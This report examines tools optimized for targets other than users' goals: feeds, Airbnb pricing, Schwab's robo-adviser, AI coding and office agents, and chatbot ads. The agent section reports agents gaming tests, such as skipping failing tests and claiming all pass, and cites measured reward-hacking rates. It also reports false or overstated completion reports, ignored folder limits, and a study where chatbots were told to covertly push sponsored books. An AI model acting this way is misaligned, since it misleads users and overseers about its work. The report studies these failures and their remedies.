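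Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The familiar example of a version without profiling is a newest-first feed of accounts the user follows, which Twitter already offered when Milli and colleagues ran their study.

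Their results give a rough idea of what a user gains by switching to a newest-first feed. Participants wanted its political tweets more than the engagement feed's, but wanted its tweets overall very slightly less. Switching is therefore most useful to people who read a lot about politics, and least useful to those who follow more accounts than they can keep up with.

Article 27 may not tell users what a feed optimizes. Freshfields, a law firm, gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. Most of these are inputs, and a platform could truthfully say that it uses watch history whether it ranks videos by how satisfied a user will be or by how long they will keep watching. The phrase "most significant criteria" could also cover the predicted actions and their weights, and a description that included them would be much more informative.

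X's published code does include the weights, but it is limited as a disclosure. The weights change often, and the one for "not interested" alone changed four times between August and early December. People who want attention have the most reason to study the weights, and Hutchinson's article presents them as posting strategies. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, adds that the feed's political preferences no longer appear in the code, because they are built into a model that learned from past engagement. A reader can see that replies have a weight of 5 without learning that insults attract replies. An audit like Milli and colleagues' was needed to show which tweets the formula favoured in practice. The numbers would probably be less useful to most users than a sentence saying that the feed predicts what they will react to and that this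 often means angrier political posts.

### When people saw what their feed had hidden

Eslami and colleagues built a tool that showed participants everything their friends had posted next to the stories that Facebook had shown them. Many participants were shocked or angry at first. But when they could move stories between "shown" and "hidden", they moved only 17% on average. More than half came to appreciate the filtering, because much of what it hid didn't interest them. They disagreed more about which friends to show, moving 43% of them between groups that Facebook showed often, sometimes or rarely.

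Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Of these, 21 said they had begun trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed's settings for the first time, and most of them had started sorting by "Most Recent". Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by liking a post so that its author's posts would keep appearing. Satisfaction was the same or higher for 24 and lower for 6, including one person who stopped using Facebook because it had felt "like I was being lied to".

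The demonstration seems to have changed behaviour without making most people unhappy with the feed. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study had no control group, the changes were self-reported, and people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply. The participants also spent one to three hours in the lab, much of it looking at posts from their own friends, whereas an Article 27 explanation is a passage in a platform's terms and conditions.

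## Pricing and investing tools that also serve their owner

A badly ranked feed mostly wastes its users' time. When a tool that sets prices or invests savings is optimized for something other than the user's goal, it costs the user money, and the company that supplies the tool may profit as a result. Airbnb's Smart Pricing sets nightly rates for people who rent out their homes, and Airbnb earns a commission on each booking. A robo-adviser from the US broker Charles Schwab invests clients' savings automatically, and Schwab earned money on the part it kept in cash. Many Airbnb hosts suspected that the tool worked against them and left it off, and some lost income by doing so. Schwab's clients had less reason to be suspicious, because the company misdescribed how it chose their investments.

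### How Smart Pricing sets a rate

Airbnb launched Smart Pricing, a free and optional tool, in late 2015. A host who turns it on sets a minimum and a maximum price, and the tool adjusts the rate for each open night within that range.

*Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing* (Ye, Qian and colleagues, 2018) describes two main models. The first estimates the chance that a guest will book a particular listing for a particular night. It uses the listing's size, location and reviews, the date, how far ahead the night is, and how many people are searching nearby. Running this model at many prices gives a rough demand curve, which shows the chance of a booking at each price.

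Airbnb tried multiplying each price by its chance of a booking and choosing the price with the highest expected revenue. In live tests, this often failed to maximize hosts' revenue. Demand curves for a single listing on a single night are very hard to estimate accurately.

Airbnb therefore added a second model, which starts from the host's own price and raises or lowers it according to the chance of a booking and local demand. Airbnb trains it on the results of past nights. If a guest booked a night at $100, training penalizes the model for suggesting less than $100, because the host would have earned less, but not for suggesting $100 or somewhat more. If the night stayed empty at $100, training penalizes the model for suggesting more than $100, but not for suggesting $100 or somewhat less.

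This target is a proxy for the host's revenue and leaves out what a guest costs the host. A host's own price may reflect those costs, so they can affect the suggestion indirectly. But in training, every empty night counts as a reason to charge the same or less, even if the host would rather leave the room empty than rent it for less.

### Why the host's best price is higher

Airbnb charges a percentage of the value of each booking. In the San Francisco market studied in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies* (Huang, 2021), hosts paid 3% and guests paid 14%. Airbnb's fee income is therefore highest when booking revenue is highest. But hosts also pay for cleaning, laundry, electricity and wear, and spend their own time. A higher price brings fewer guests and therefore lower costs, so the price that maximizes a host's profit is above the one that maximizes revenue.

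Suppose the chance of a booking at price P is 1 − P/200. Expected revenue is P(1 − P/200), which peaks at $100. If a guest costs the host $40 a night, expected profit is (P − 40)(1 − P/200), which peaks at $120. (This ignores the commission, but a 3% fee would raise the host's best price by less than a dollar.)

| Nightly price | Chance of a booking | Expected revenue | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
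| $100 | 50% | $50.00 | $30.00 |
| $120 | 40% | $48.00 | $32.00 |
| $130 | 35% | $45.50 | $31.50 |
| $150 | 25% | $37.50 | $27.50 |

If a host who charged $130 let a revenue-maximizing tool lower the price to $100, revenue would rise by 10% but profit would fall by 5%. The extra bookings would add an average of $4.50 a night in revenue and $6 in costs. The same tool would help a host who had been charging $150, raising expected profit from $27.50 to $30 a night. In this example, the tool's price is more profitable for the host than any price above $140.

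Airbnb hosts have made much the same complaint. In *How Smart Pricing Works*, Lizzie, then an Airbnb community manager, told hosts that the goal was "to increase your chance of getting booked". One host replied that "our goal is not to maximize occupancy" and that lower prices meant more cleaning and more wear on linens. This host would rather leave a room empty than accept many of the suggested prices. According to Simon Business School, Uber drivers have a similar problem because the company's pricing algorithm can't account for what each driver's time is worth.

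Low price suggestions do not show that Airbnb built the tool to maximize its own income. When one host cuts prices, some of the extra bookings come from other hosts, who also pay Airbnb a commission. A tool that maximized Airbnb's total commission would account for those lost bookings and set higher prices. Hanazawa (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform*, simulated such a tool with Tokyo data. Prices for hosts who used it rose to as much as 1.5 times their previous level, and Airbnb's commission revenue rose by an average of 38%. Hanazawa treats this case as hypothetical because Airbnb says that it maximizes each host's revenue.

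Airbnb may still have other reasons to prefer low prices, such as attracting more guests. In *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces*, Airbnb researchers Wu and Schmierer (2024) write that the company's pricing tools make stays more affordable for guests while helping hosts get more bookings.

### Whether hosts earned more

The most favourable evidence comes from *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021), which used the launch of Smart Pricing as a natural experiment, with data on 2,118 US hosts who adopted it and 7,278 who did not. Adopters' average nightly rate fell by 5.7%, and their average daily revenue rose by 8.6%.

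These figures cover revenue, but they also allow a rough estimate of profit. If rates fell by 5.7% and revenue rose by 8.6%, adopters must have filled about 15% more nights (1.086/0.943 = 1.15). A host with those average changes would have made more profit as long as each booked night cost the host less than about 57% of the original price. Huang estimates a median cost of $37 a night in San Francisco, about 25% of the median price of $150. This suggests that the typical adopter's profit rose too, by about 6%.

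Kim's (2020) dissertation, *Cross-Market Impact and Technology Adoption in the Sharing Economy*, is less favourable to Smart Pricing. It followed 275 listings in Austin, Texas, and estimated each host's costs from their pricing. Smart Pricing's suggestions averaged $14.85 below the prices hosts charged. In 42.5% of the months studied, a host would have earned less profit from the suggested price than from their own fixed "base" price. On average, the suggested price would have earned 18.3% less profit than the most profitable price for each month.

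The 18.3% figure compares Smart Pricing with the most profitable price, which is a high standard because few hosts can find that price every month. Huang estimates that only about 15% of San Francisco listings had prices that responded fully to changes in demand, and that about half of hosts found such pricing too difficult. The base price is a more realistic comparison for most people, and Smart Pricing did at least as well as the base price in 57.5% of months. Kim also had to reconstruct many of the suggestions from Airbnb's published method, because only hosts who used the tool had suggestions on record. The reconstructed prices were off by an average of 7%, more than the average gap of $14.85, which is about 5% of the average price of about $278.

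Huang simulated a San Francisco market in which Airbnb set every price to maximize revenue. Prices fell, guests and Airbnb gained, and most hosts lost. Huang also describes an experiment by Filippas and colleagues with a similar result, in which a car-rental platform took over pricing from the cars' owners. Prices fell and revenue rose, but many owners left.

These results are compatible. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues studied hosts who chose the tool, probably including many whose prices had been too high or too rigid. Huang imposed it on all hosts, including those with high costs and those who already priced well. So Smart Pricing probably raised profit for many of the hosts who used it, but it would not necessarily do the same for every host who didn't.

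### What hosts lose by leaving the tool off

Only 21.8% of the listings in Kim's data ever used Smart Pricing. Hanazawa reports a similar rate, about 22%, in the data that Foroughifar and Mehta used for *The Challenges of Deploying an Algorithmic Pricing Tool*. Kim found that most posts about Smart Pricing on one hosts' forum expressed suspicion that it favoured Airbnb. Such suspicion can cost a host as much as misplaced trust. In the example above, a host who charges the ideal $120 and turns the tool on loses $2 a night, while one who charges $150 and refuses to use it loses $2.50.

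Kim's model shows how a mistaken suspicion could persist. It assumes that a host thinks of each suggestion as

suggested price = best price × (1 + bias + noise)

where the bias is how far the host believes the tool tends to over- or underprice. At the end of the month, the host works out from the bookings what the best price would have been, compares it with the suggestion and revises their estimate of the bias. But hosts see suggestions only if they use the tool or set custom prices in the calendar. Those who keep a fixed price never see the evidence that could change their minds.

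However, low use does not necessarily mean that hosts distrusted the tool. Kim estimates that at launch they expected its suggestions to be only 2.5% above the best price, though this estimate is based on part of the data. Hosts switched the tool on or off in only 2% of months, which Kim attributes, in the model, to a switching cost equivalent to $84. Many may have kept the setting they started with.

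Black hosts lost more than White hosts by not adopting the tool. Before the launch, White hosts earned $12.16 more per day than Black hosts with similar properties. Among adopters, this gap shrank by 71.3%, so adopting raised Black hosts' daily earnings by about $8.70 more than White hosts'. The tool cut both groups' prices by similar amounts, but Black hosts gained more bookings from the cuts. However, Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt, so the overall gap grew.

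Some of the Black hosts who left the tool off were right to do so. Mehta writes in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?* that only those in the lower three quarters by socioeconomic status stood to gain, and that adoption was lowest in the top quarter. Tech Brew (2021) notes that the cause of the overall difference in adoption is unclear. Black hosts may have distrusted Airbnb more, heard less about the tool or had other reasons. Airbnb told Tech Brew that the number of active US listings using Smart Pricing had grown by more than 50% in three years as it taught hosts about the benefits.

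Hosts can also use the suggestions without handing over the decision. In Kim's data, the extra daily revenue associated with custom pricing was $16.70 higher after the launch than before it, after controlling for hosts' growing experience. A likely reason is that hosts who set custom prices could now see Airbnb's suggestions while setting them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that hosts can learn about demand from a tool even when its target differs from their goal.

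### Schwab's cash allocation

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser, a service that uses software to choose and manage a mix of investments. Schwab advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. Every portfolio included some cash, which Schwab moved to its affiliated bank. The bank lent the cash out, and Schwab kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest paid to clients.

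From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's official disclosures said that the amount of cash in clients' portfolios came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and that the service would seek "optimal return[s]". But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, reported in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that the company's own analyses showed the cash would earn clients less for the same amount of risk under most market conditions. The SEC's enforcement director said that Schwab really based the amount on "how much money the company wanted to make".

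A lower return alone would not show that clients were worse off, because cash usually makes a portfolio safer. But Schwab's analyses indicated that clients could usually have earned more at the same level of risk.

How much each client lost depended on their cash allocation and on the markets. Suppose a client had $50,000 in the service, with 10% in cash, and a different mix with the same risk would have earned 4 percentage points more on that $5,000. The client would have earned $200 less a year, and no statement would have listed it as a charge. In a year when markets fell, the cash might have saved them money.

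In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. About $52 million was disgorgement (repayment of improper gains) with interest, and $135 million was a penalty, so the total is not an estimate of what clients lost. Six days before the SEC's order, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action that clients had brought over the same service, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022).

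Airbnb's hosts could at least compare a suggested price with what guests had paid them before. Schwab's clients could see how much cash they held, but to judge whether it was too much, they would have had to compare their portfolios with others of equal risk, as Schwab had done. Reading the disclosures carefully would have made a client's beliefs less accurate, because the disclosures described the target as the best return for the client, and that target had not determined the amount of cash.

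### Telling users whose interest a tool serves

Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023) tells hosts that the tool uses "hundreds of factors", including search activity and nearby bookings, and that it can help them "optimize" their pricing. It doesn't say whether the price maximizes bookings, revenue or profit. Many descriptions of social media feeds also list inputs without saying what the system optimizes.

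It would be more useful to tell hosts that the tool is designed to maximize revenue and has no data on their costs. Hosts could then adjust its suggestions. When the chance of a booking falls in a straight line as the price rises, as in the example, the host's best price is always the revenue-maximizing price plus half the cost of a guest. A host with $40 costs should add $20 to each suggestion, on both busy and quiet nights. Real demand curves are less tidy, but hosts would usually still need to raise the suggested price.

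The minimum price that Smart Pricing lets hosts set is a poor substitute. A minimum of $120 would produce the best price in the example, but it would leave the room empty on a quiet night when nobody would pay more than $120 and the host's best price would be $80. Huang proposes that Airbnb decide how prices vary from night to night while each host sets the overall level. In Huang's simulation, this removed almost all the losses from poor pricing because it combined Airbnb's knowledge of demand with the host's knowledge of costs.

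Airbnb could also show hosts the chance of a booking at different prices and let them do their own calculation. Its "price tips" came close to this by marking each night green or red according to the chance of a booking at the current price, as Airbnb's engineers explain.

No published experiment appears to have told some hosts what Smart Pricing maximizes and compared their earnings with those of other hosts. The closest evidence is a simulation by Kim in which hosts knew how far the month's suggestions were from the most profitable prices. Use of the tool fell by 1.66%, and profit rose by an average of only 0.49%. The effect was probably small partly because only 10% to 15% of hosts were using the tool at any time after its first months, so there were few mistaken adopters to warn. The average could also hide larger gains for some hosts. Hosts who knew the size of the tool's error would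 also know more than hosts told only that it served Airbnb as well.

Schwab's disclosure first had to be true. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015 2018 Disclosures* includes newer wording that mentions lower performance "under certain market conditions", such as when riskier assets do better than cash. The SEC had found that Schwab's earlier analyses showed a loss under most conditions, so a client could still underestimate how often the cash would cost them money. An expected cost in dollars per year, next to the claim that there was no advisory fee, would be easier to compare with what other advisers charge.

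Clients would also need some assurance that the figure was accurate. The false disclosures were used for more than three years, and the evidence against them included internal company analyses. The settlement required the subsidiaries to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosure and advertising policies and make sure the subsidiaries followed them.

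## Coding and office agents that pass the check but miss the goal

People who hand work to an AI agent often depend on the agent's own description of what it did, much as Schwab's clients depended on the company's description of how it invested their money. An agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out, for example by editing files, running commands or sending emails. Claude Code and Cursor are widely used for programming, while OpenClaw also handles email, documents and schedules.

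### From asking to delegating

Someone who tells an agent to fix a bug, instead of asking a chatbot how to fix it, gives up the decision whether to make the change, along with several others. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people delegate with short instructions that leave much unsaid. The agent has to interpret the request, choose a plan, and decide which actions to take and how to report them. It can depart from what the user expected at any of these stages, even if it finishes the task.

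A user can reject bad advice before acting on it, but an agent has already acted by the time it reports back, and the user may see only a summary. Overreliance on an agent therefore often means accepting a false or incomplete report.

### How training on tests can go wrong

A test in programming is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. Tests are convenient for training because they grade work automatically. The model attempts a task, the tests run, and training makes whatever led to a pass more likely. The training target, passing the tests, is a proxy for the user's goal of working software.

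Suppose honest work passes the tests in 40% of attempts, while a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem always passes. If a pass earns one point and a failure earns nothing, honest work earns 0.4 points on average and the shortcut earns 1. If the developers catch a share d of the shortcuts and give them no points, the shortcut earns 1 − d on average, so they would have to catch more than 60% of shortcuts for honest work to earn more. On a harder task, where honest work passes only 5% of the time, they would have to catch more than 95%.

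This would help explain why the evaluation group METR found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks, as Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Shortcuts are also easier when the agent can change the tests. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that some coding benchmarks run their tests on the files the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls.

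An agent can also pass the check without tampering with anything. *SpecBench* (2026) studies larger programs in which agents build features that work separately but not together. Tests that check one feature at a time would miss this.

### A job from request to report

One Cursor user complained that an agent, asked to make failing tests pass, "added @skip and won". A skip marker tells the testing software not to run a test. Programmers have good reasons to use one, such as when a feature isn't finished. The invented example below shows how such a job might go.

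An online shop has a discount code that should take 10% off any order, but it does nothing, so a $50 order still costs $50. The shop's software has 40 tests, and the three that cover discounts fail. The owner tells an agent, "Make the failing tests pass." The agent tries a few changes, can't find the fault and marks the three tests to be skipped. The testing software then reports 37 passed, 3 skipped and 0 failed, which most such software treats as a success.

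| | The discount job |
|---|---|
| What the owner wanted | Customers with the code pay $45 for a $50 order |
| What the owner asked for | The three failing tests pass |
| What the agent achieved | No test fails, because three no longer run |
| The agent's completion report | "All tests now pass" |
| An accurate report | "37 tests pass. I turned off the other three, and the discount still doesn't work" |

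The agent hasn't done even what the owner literally asked, because the three tests never passed. But the owner sees no failures and a confident report, and may not find out until a customer complains. Telling the agent not to touch the tests would prevent this shortcut, but it could still write code that charges $45 for a $50 order and ignores the discount on every other order.

Another user described a similar problem in office work. They measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and it began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

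Coding agents may rarely skip tests in ordinary programming. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of work by four agents and found no added skip markers. But it confirmed 13 cases in which agents overstated what they had achieved, including some in which an agent said it had finished but its work passed none of the hidden tests.

### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents. They identified 23 kinds of failure and used a language model to find examples. The model flagged 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels, it was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

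Passing the check while missing the goal, which the researchers call "deceptive optimization", made up only 1.9% of the failures. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Reporting actions the agent never took made up 10.3%, and acting outside the task made up 7.5%.

These are shares of complaints, and they don't show how often agents fail. The number of complaints about a failure depends on three things:

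complaints = times it happens × chance the user notices × chance the user posts about it

Suppose an agent games a test in 10% of tasks, and users notice one in ten of those cases. It also gets stuck in 5% of tasks, and users notice nine in ten of those. If users are equally likely to post about either problem once they notice it, getting stuck will produce 4.5 times as many complaints, although it happens half as often.

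Users' memories are also an unreliable guide to these failures. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who regularly used agents and first asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. With these prompts, each of the 23 categories matched at least one person's experience.

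| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Disclosing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |

Across all 23 categories, the survey figures had almost no correlation with either the Reddit shares or what participants remembered unprompted. No participant mentioned flattery or excessive apology at the start, although 13 of the 16 people asked about it later said they had experienced it.

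The survey figures are rough too. Only 17 people answered, so the true share of such users who have knowingly encountered test-gaming could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. Describing a scenario also can't remind people of something they never noticed. If someone's agent skipped three tests last month and reported success without their noticing, they would sincerely answer that this had never happened to them.

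Participants judged the more severe failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories). This may partly reflect who was answering. People who had experienced a failure, and so must have noticed it at least once, rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Rare failures would therefore tend to look both worse and harder to spot, because fewer participants had experienced them.

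### Measurements from 2026

Researchers can measure test-gaming directly by giving a model a task with no honest solution, so any pass must come from a shortcut. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model cheated less than the earlier Opus 4.6 on two sets of such tasks.

| Model and task | Cheating rate, ordinary prompt | Cheating rate when told not to |
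|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Telling the models not to cheat usually helped, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when told not to. Most real tasks can be solved honestly, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

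Developers report that newer models behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that this model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how much test-gaming fell.

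The largest improvement in the developers' figures is in how honestly models report their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in one test, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

Smyth and colleagues got much worse results from Fable 5 on a different task. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain how much they had covered. All the files fit within each model's memory limits. The researchers then checked each run's record to see which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

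Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of them. Anthropic's low figure therefore doesn't apply to every kind of work. A model may have learned to describe its code changes honestly and still exaggerate how much it has read.

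Selective reading is often sensible, and a user might not care about an unopened file. But Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Coding agents' reports on real work are also often unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from programmers' sessions against records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

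They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes after doing real work and passing real checks. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it.

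Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was under 6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the average. Claims that nobody challenged could create more work, for instance if another agent later builds on them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this, because finished code is easier to reward than an honest account of it. If a grader rewards a confident claim of success without checking the records, training can reinforce such claims even when the work is poor.

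### Regretting a task that went well

An agent can also do roughly what it was asked and still leave the user unhappy. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the student first.

Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation step as a risk. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked first. On a five-point scale, students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email, 2.50 for comparing internship offers and 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit.

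The agent had been told to draft and send the email, so it had not clearly disobeyed. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still expected it to stop for a review. To the student, "send" apparently meant something like "send once I have looked at it". The student was wrong about what the agent would do before finishing, and a test of whether the email arrived would not have revealed that.

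Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students objected because the email reached another person and couldn't be recalled. This is plausible, although the study can't separate the two reasons. Checking an assignment was meant to be the highest-stakes task, but the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 out of 5, so students may have objected partly to its quality. The students were also using invented documents, so they may have been more relaxed about the other tasks than they would be with their own files.

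Students were also surprised by actions that were easy to undo. Eight of the 20 commented on the agent writing a schedule file to their folder without telling them, even though the schedule was useful.

### Previewing the plan

A plan preview shows what an agent intends to do before it starts. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which evaluates previews for spreadsheet agents, notes that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's VS Code all offer them. In the discount example, a plan that included "skip the three failing tests" would have given the owner a chance to object.

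Users don't always read an agent's plans carefully. In interviews for *Waypoint* (2026), six people said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or went straight past them. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Participants often checked whether the agent had understood the request, but not whether its plan would work.

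Careful readers can also choose the worse plan. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) examined 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful of two plans. Some flaws appeared only when people tried to follow the plan. One plan relied on a single web search, which returned an irrelevant page, while the alternative split the question into two smaller searches and worked every time. According to Pochampally and colleagues, an earlier experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), showed that people easily misjudge agents whose plans look plausible but contain subtle errors.

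An agent may not follow even a good plan. A *Waypoint* participant had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out. In the discount example, the agent might really plan to repair the code, get the owner's approval, and turn to skip markers only after the repair failed.

Previews seem most useful just before an action that is hard to undo. Fifteen of the 20 students in the OpenClaw study asked for better previews, and reading one email is much easier than judging a long technical plan. But the study didn't test a version of the agent with previews, so it can't show whether previews would have helped students catch more mistakes.

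### Setting limits in advance

Users can also state what an agent may and may not do. When survey participants described how they would work differently after a failure, 36% of the remedies they proposed were changes to their instructions, more than any other kind. Instructions don't help if the agent ignores them, and ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common complaint on Reddit, at 13.0%. Such complaints fell during the 18 months of the study. In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues based on real complaints, a user told an agent to work in only one folder. The agent edited a file elsewhere, and did it again a few minutes after the user reminded it.

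Limits built into the software are firmer, because an agent can't accidentally edit a folder it can't access. Pochampally and colleagues propose settings for different kinds of action, such as always asking before sending an email and never asking before searching files. Too many questions would bring back the habit of pressing Enter. Reddit users also complained about agents that kept asking after being told to proceed. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured clearer instructions and checking by hand. This may mean permissions are less practical than they sound, or that people who already have a routine for catching errors see less need for them.

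### Reporting what nobody checked

Hasan and Biswas, whose work Yang and colleagues review, recommend tying agents' status reports to records of the commands they ran and the changes they made. A report could also list what nobody has checked. For the discount job, it could show that 37 tests passed, that three did not run and that nobody has tried the code on a real order. The owner could then see that the testing was incomplete without having to understand the program.

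When an agent admits partial work or failure, the admission is probably reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that made such admissions. All nine reports that the records did not support had claimed completion. A user with limited time can therefore focus on checking reports that claim completion. A report that mentions no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

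It is less clear that better reports would help users catch more errors. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who weren't programmers often missed serious flaws in AI-written data analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. That general warning is less useful than a list of specific things nobody had tested. One experienced user in Mittal and colleagues' survey had stopped relying on summaries and now always looked through the changes. A programmer who did this would see the skip markers, but a shop owner might not.

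Another program could compare the report with the records for people who can't read code. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build one that checks each claim for the kinds of error they had found in real reports. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. This kind of checker could catch the false report in the discount example, because the records would show three skipped tests. It would not help if the shop's tests checked for the wrong price and the agent accurately reported that it had passed them.

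## Shopping assistants that promote sponsored products

A coding agent that skips a failing test lets down the person who deployed it, but a shopping assistant can follow its owner's instructions and still let down the shopper, because a shop can instruct it to favour whatever earns the shop the most. Airbnb and Schwab had similar conflicts of interest with their users, but their tools only set prices or chose investments, while a chatbot can also argue for its recommendation.

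### How AI companies label ads

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have carried ads since October 2024, according to a news report cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Google extended the ads to desktop in May 2025. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

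OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company always labels ads as sponsored, separates them visually from the answer and does not let them influence the answer. Only adults on the free and cheapest paid plans see ads. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and keeps them away from subjects such as health and politics. Free users can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer daily messages.

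*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares companies' official positions as of May. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers and explains how they relate to the conversation. Google may put them above, below or, in some countries, inside an AI Overview. Perplexity says that advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads. Qiu and Mei knew of no company that publicly described auctioning space within the text of an answer.

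ChatGPT optimizes its answers and its ads for different things. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful. It tells users it shows the most relevant ad first, but its guidance for advertisers describes an auction in which bids also count. Suppose the auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score. A meal-kit company that bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 1.8, and a supermarket that bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0, so the supermarket wins even though its ad is less relevant.

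The limits on ads can also change. At launch, OpenAI said in its FAQ that no ads would appear after a user generated an image (TechInformed, *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*). In October the company introduced a visual ad format, which OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Such an agent may have much the same conflict of interest as the chatbots in the experiments below, although a person who has just clicked an ad has reason to expect a sales pitch.

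### What happened when a chatbot promoted books

Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when promotion does enter the answer. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers later had to pay them its price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

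Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The software marked a random fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The experiment had five conditions. In one, a search page listed sponsored books first. In "chat placement", sponsored books came first in a row of suggestions, with neutral descriptions. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one of these, they also added a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, and in another, they also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

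| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
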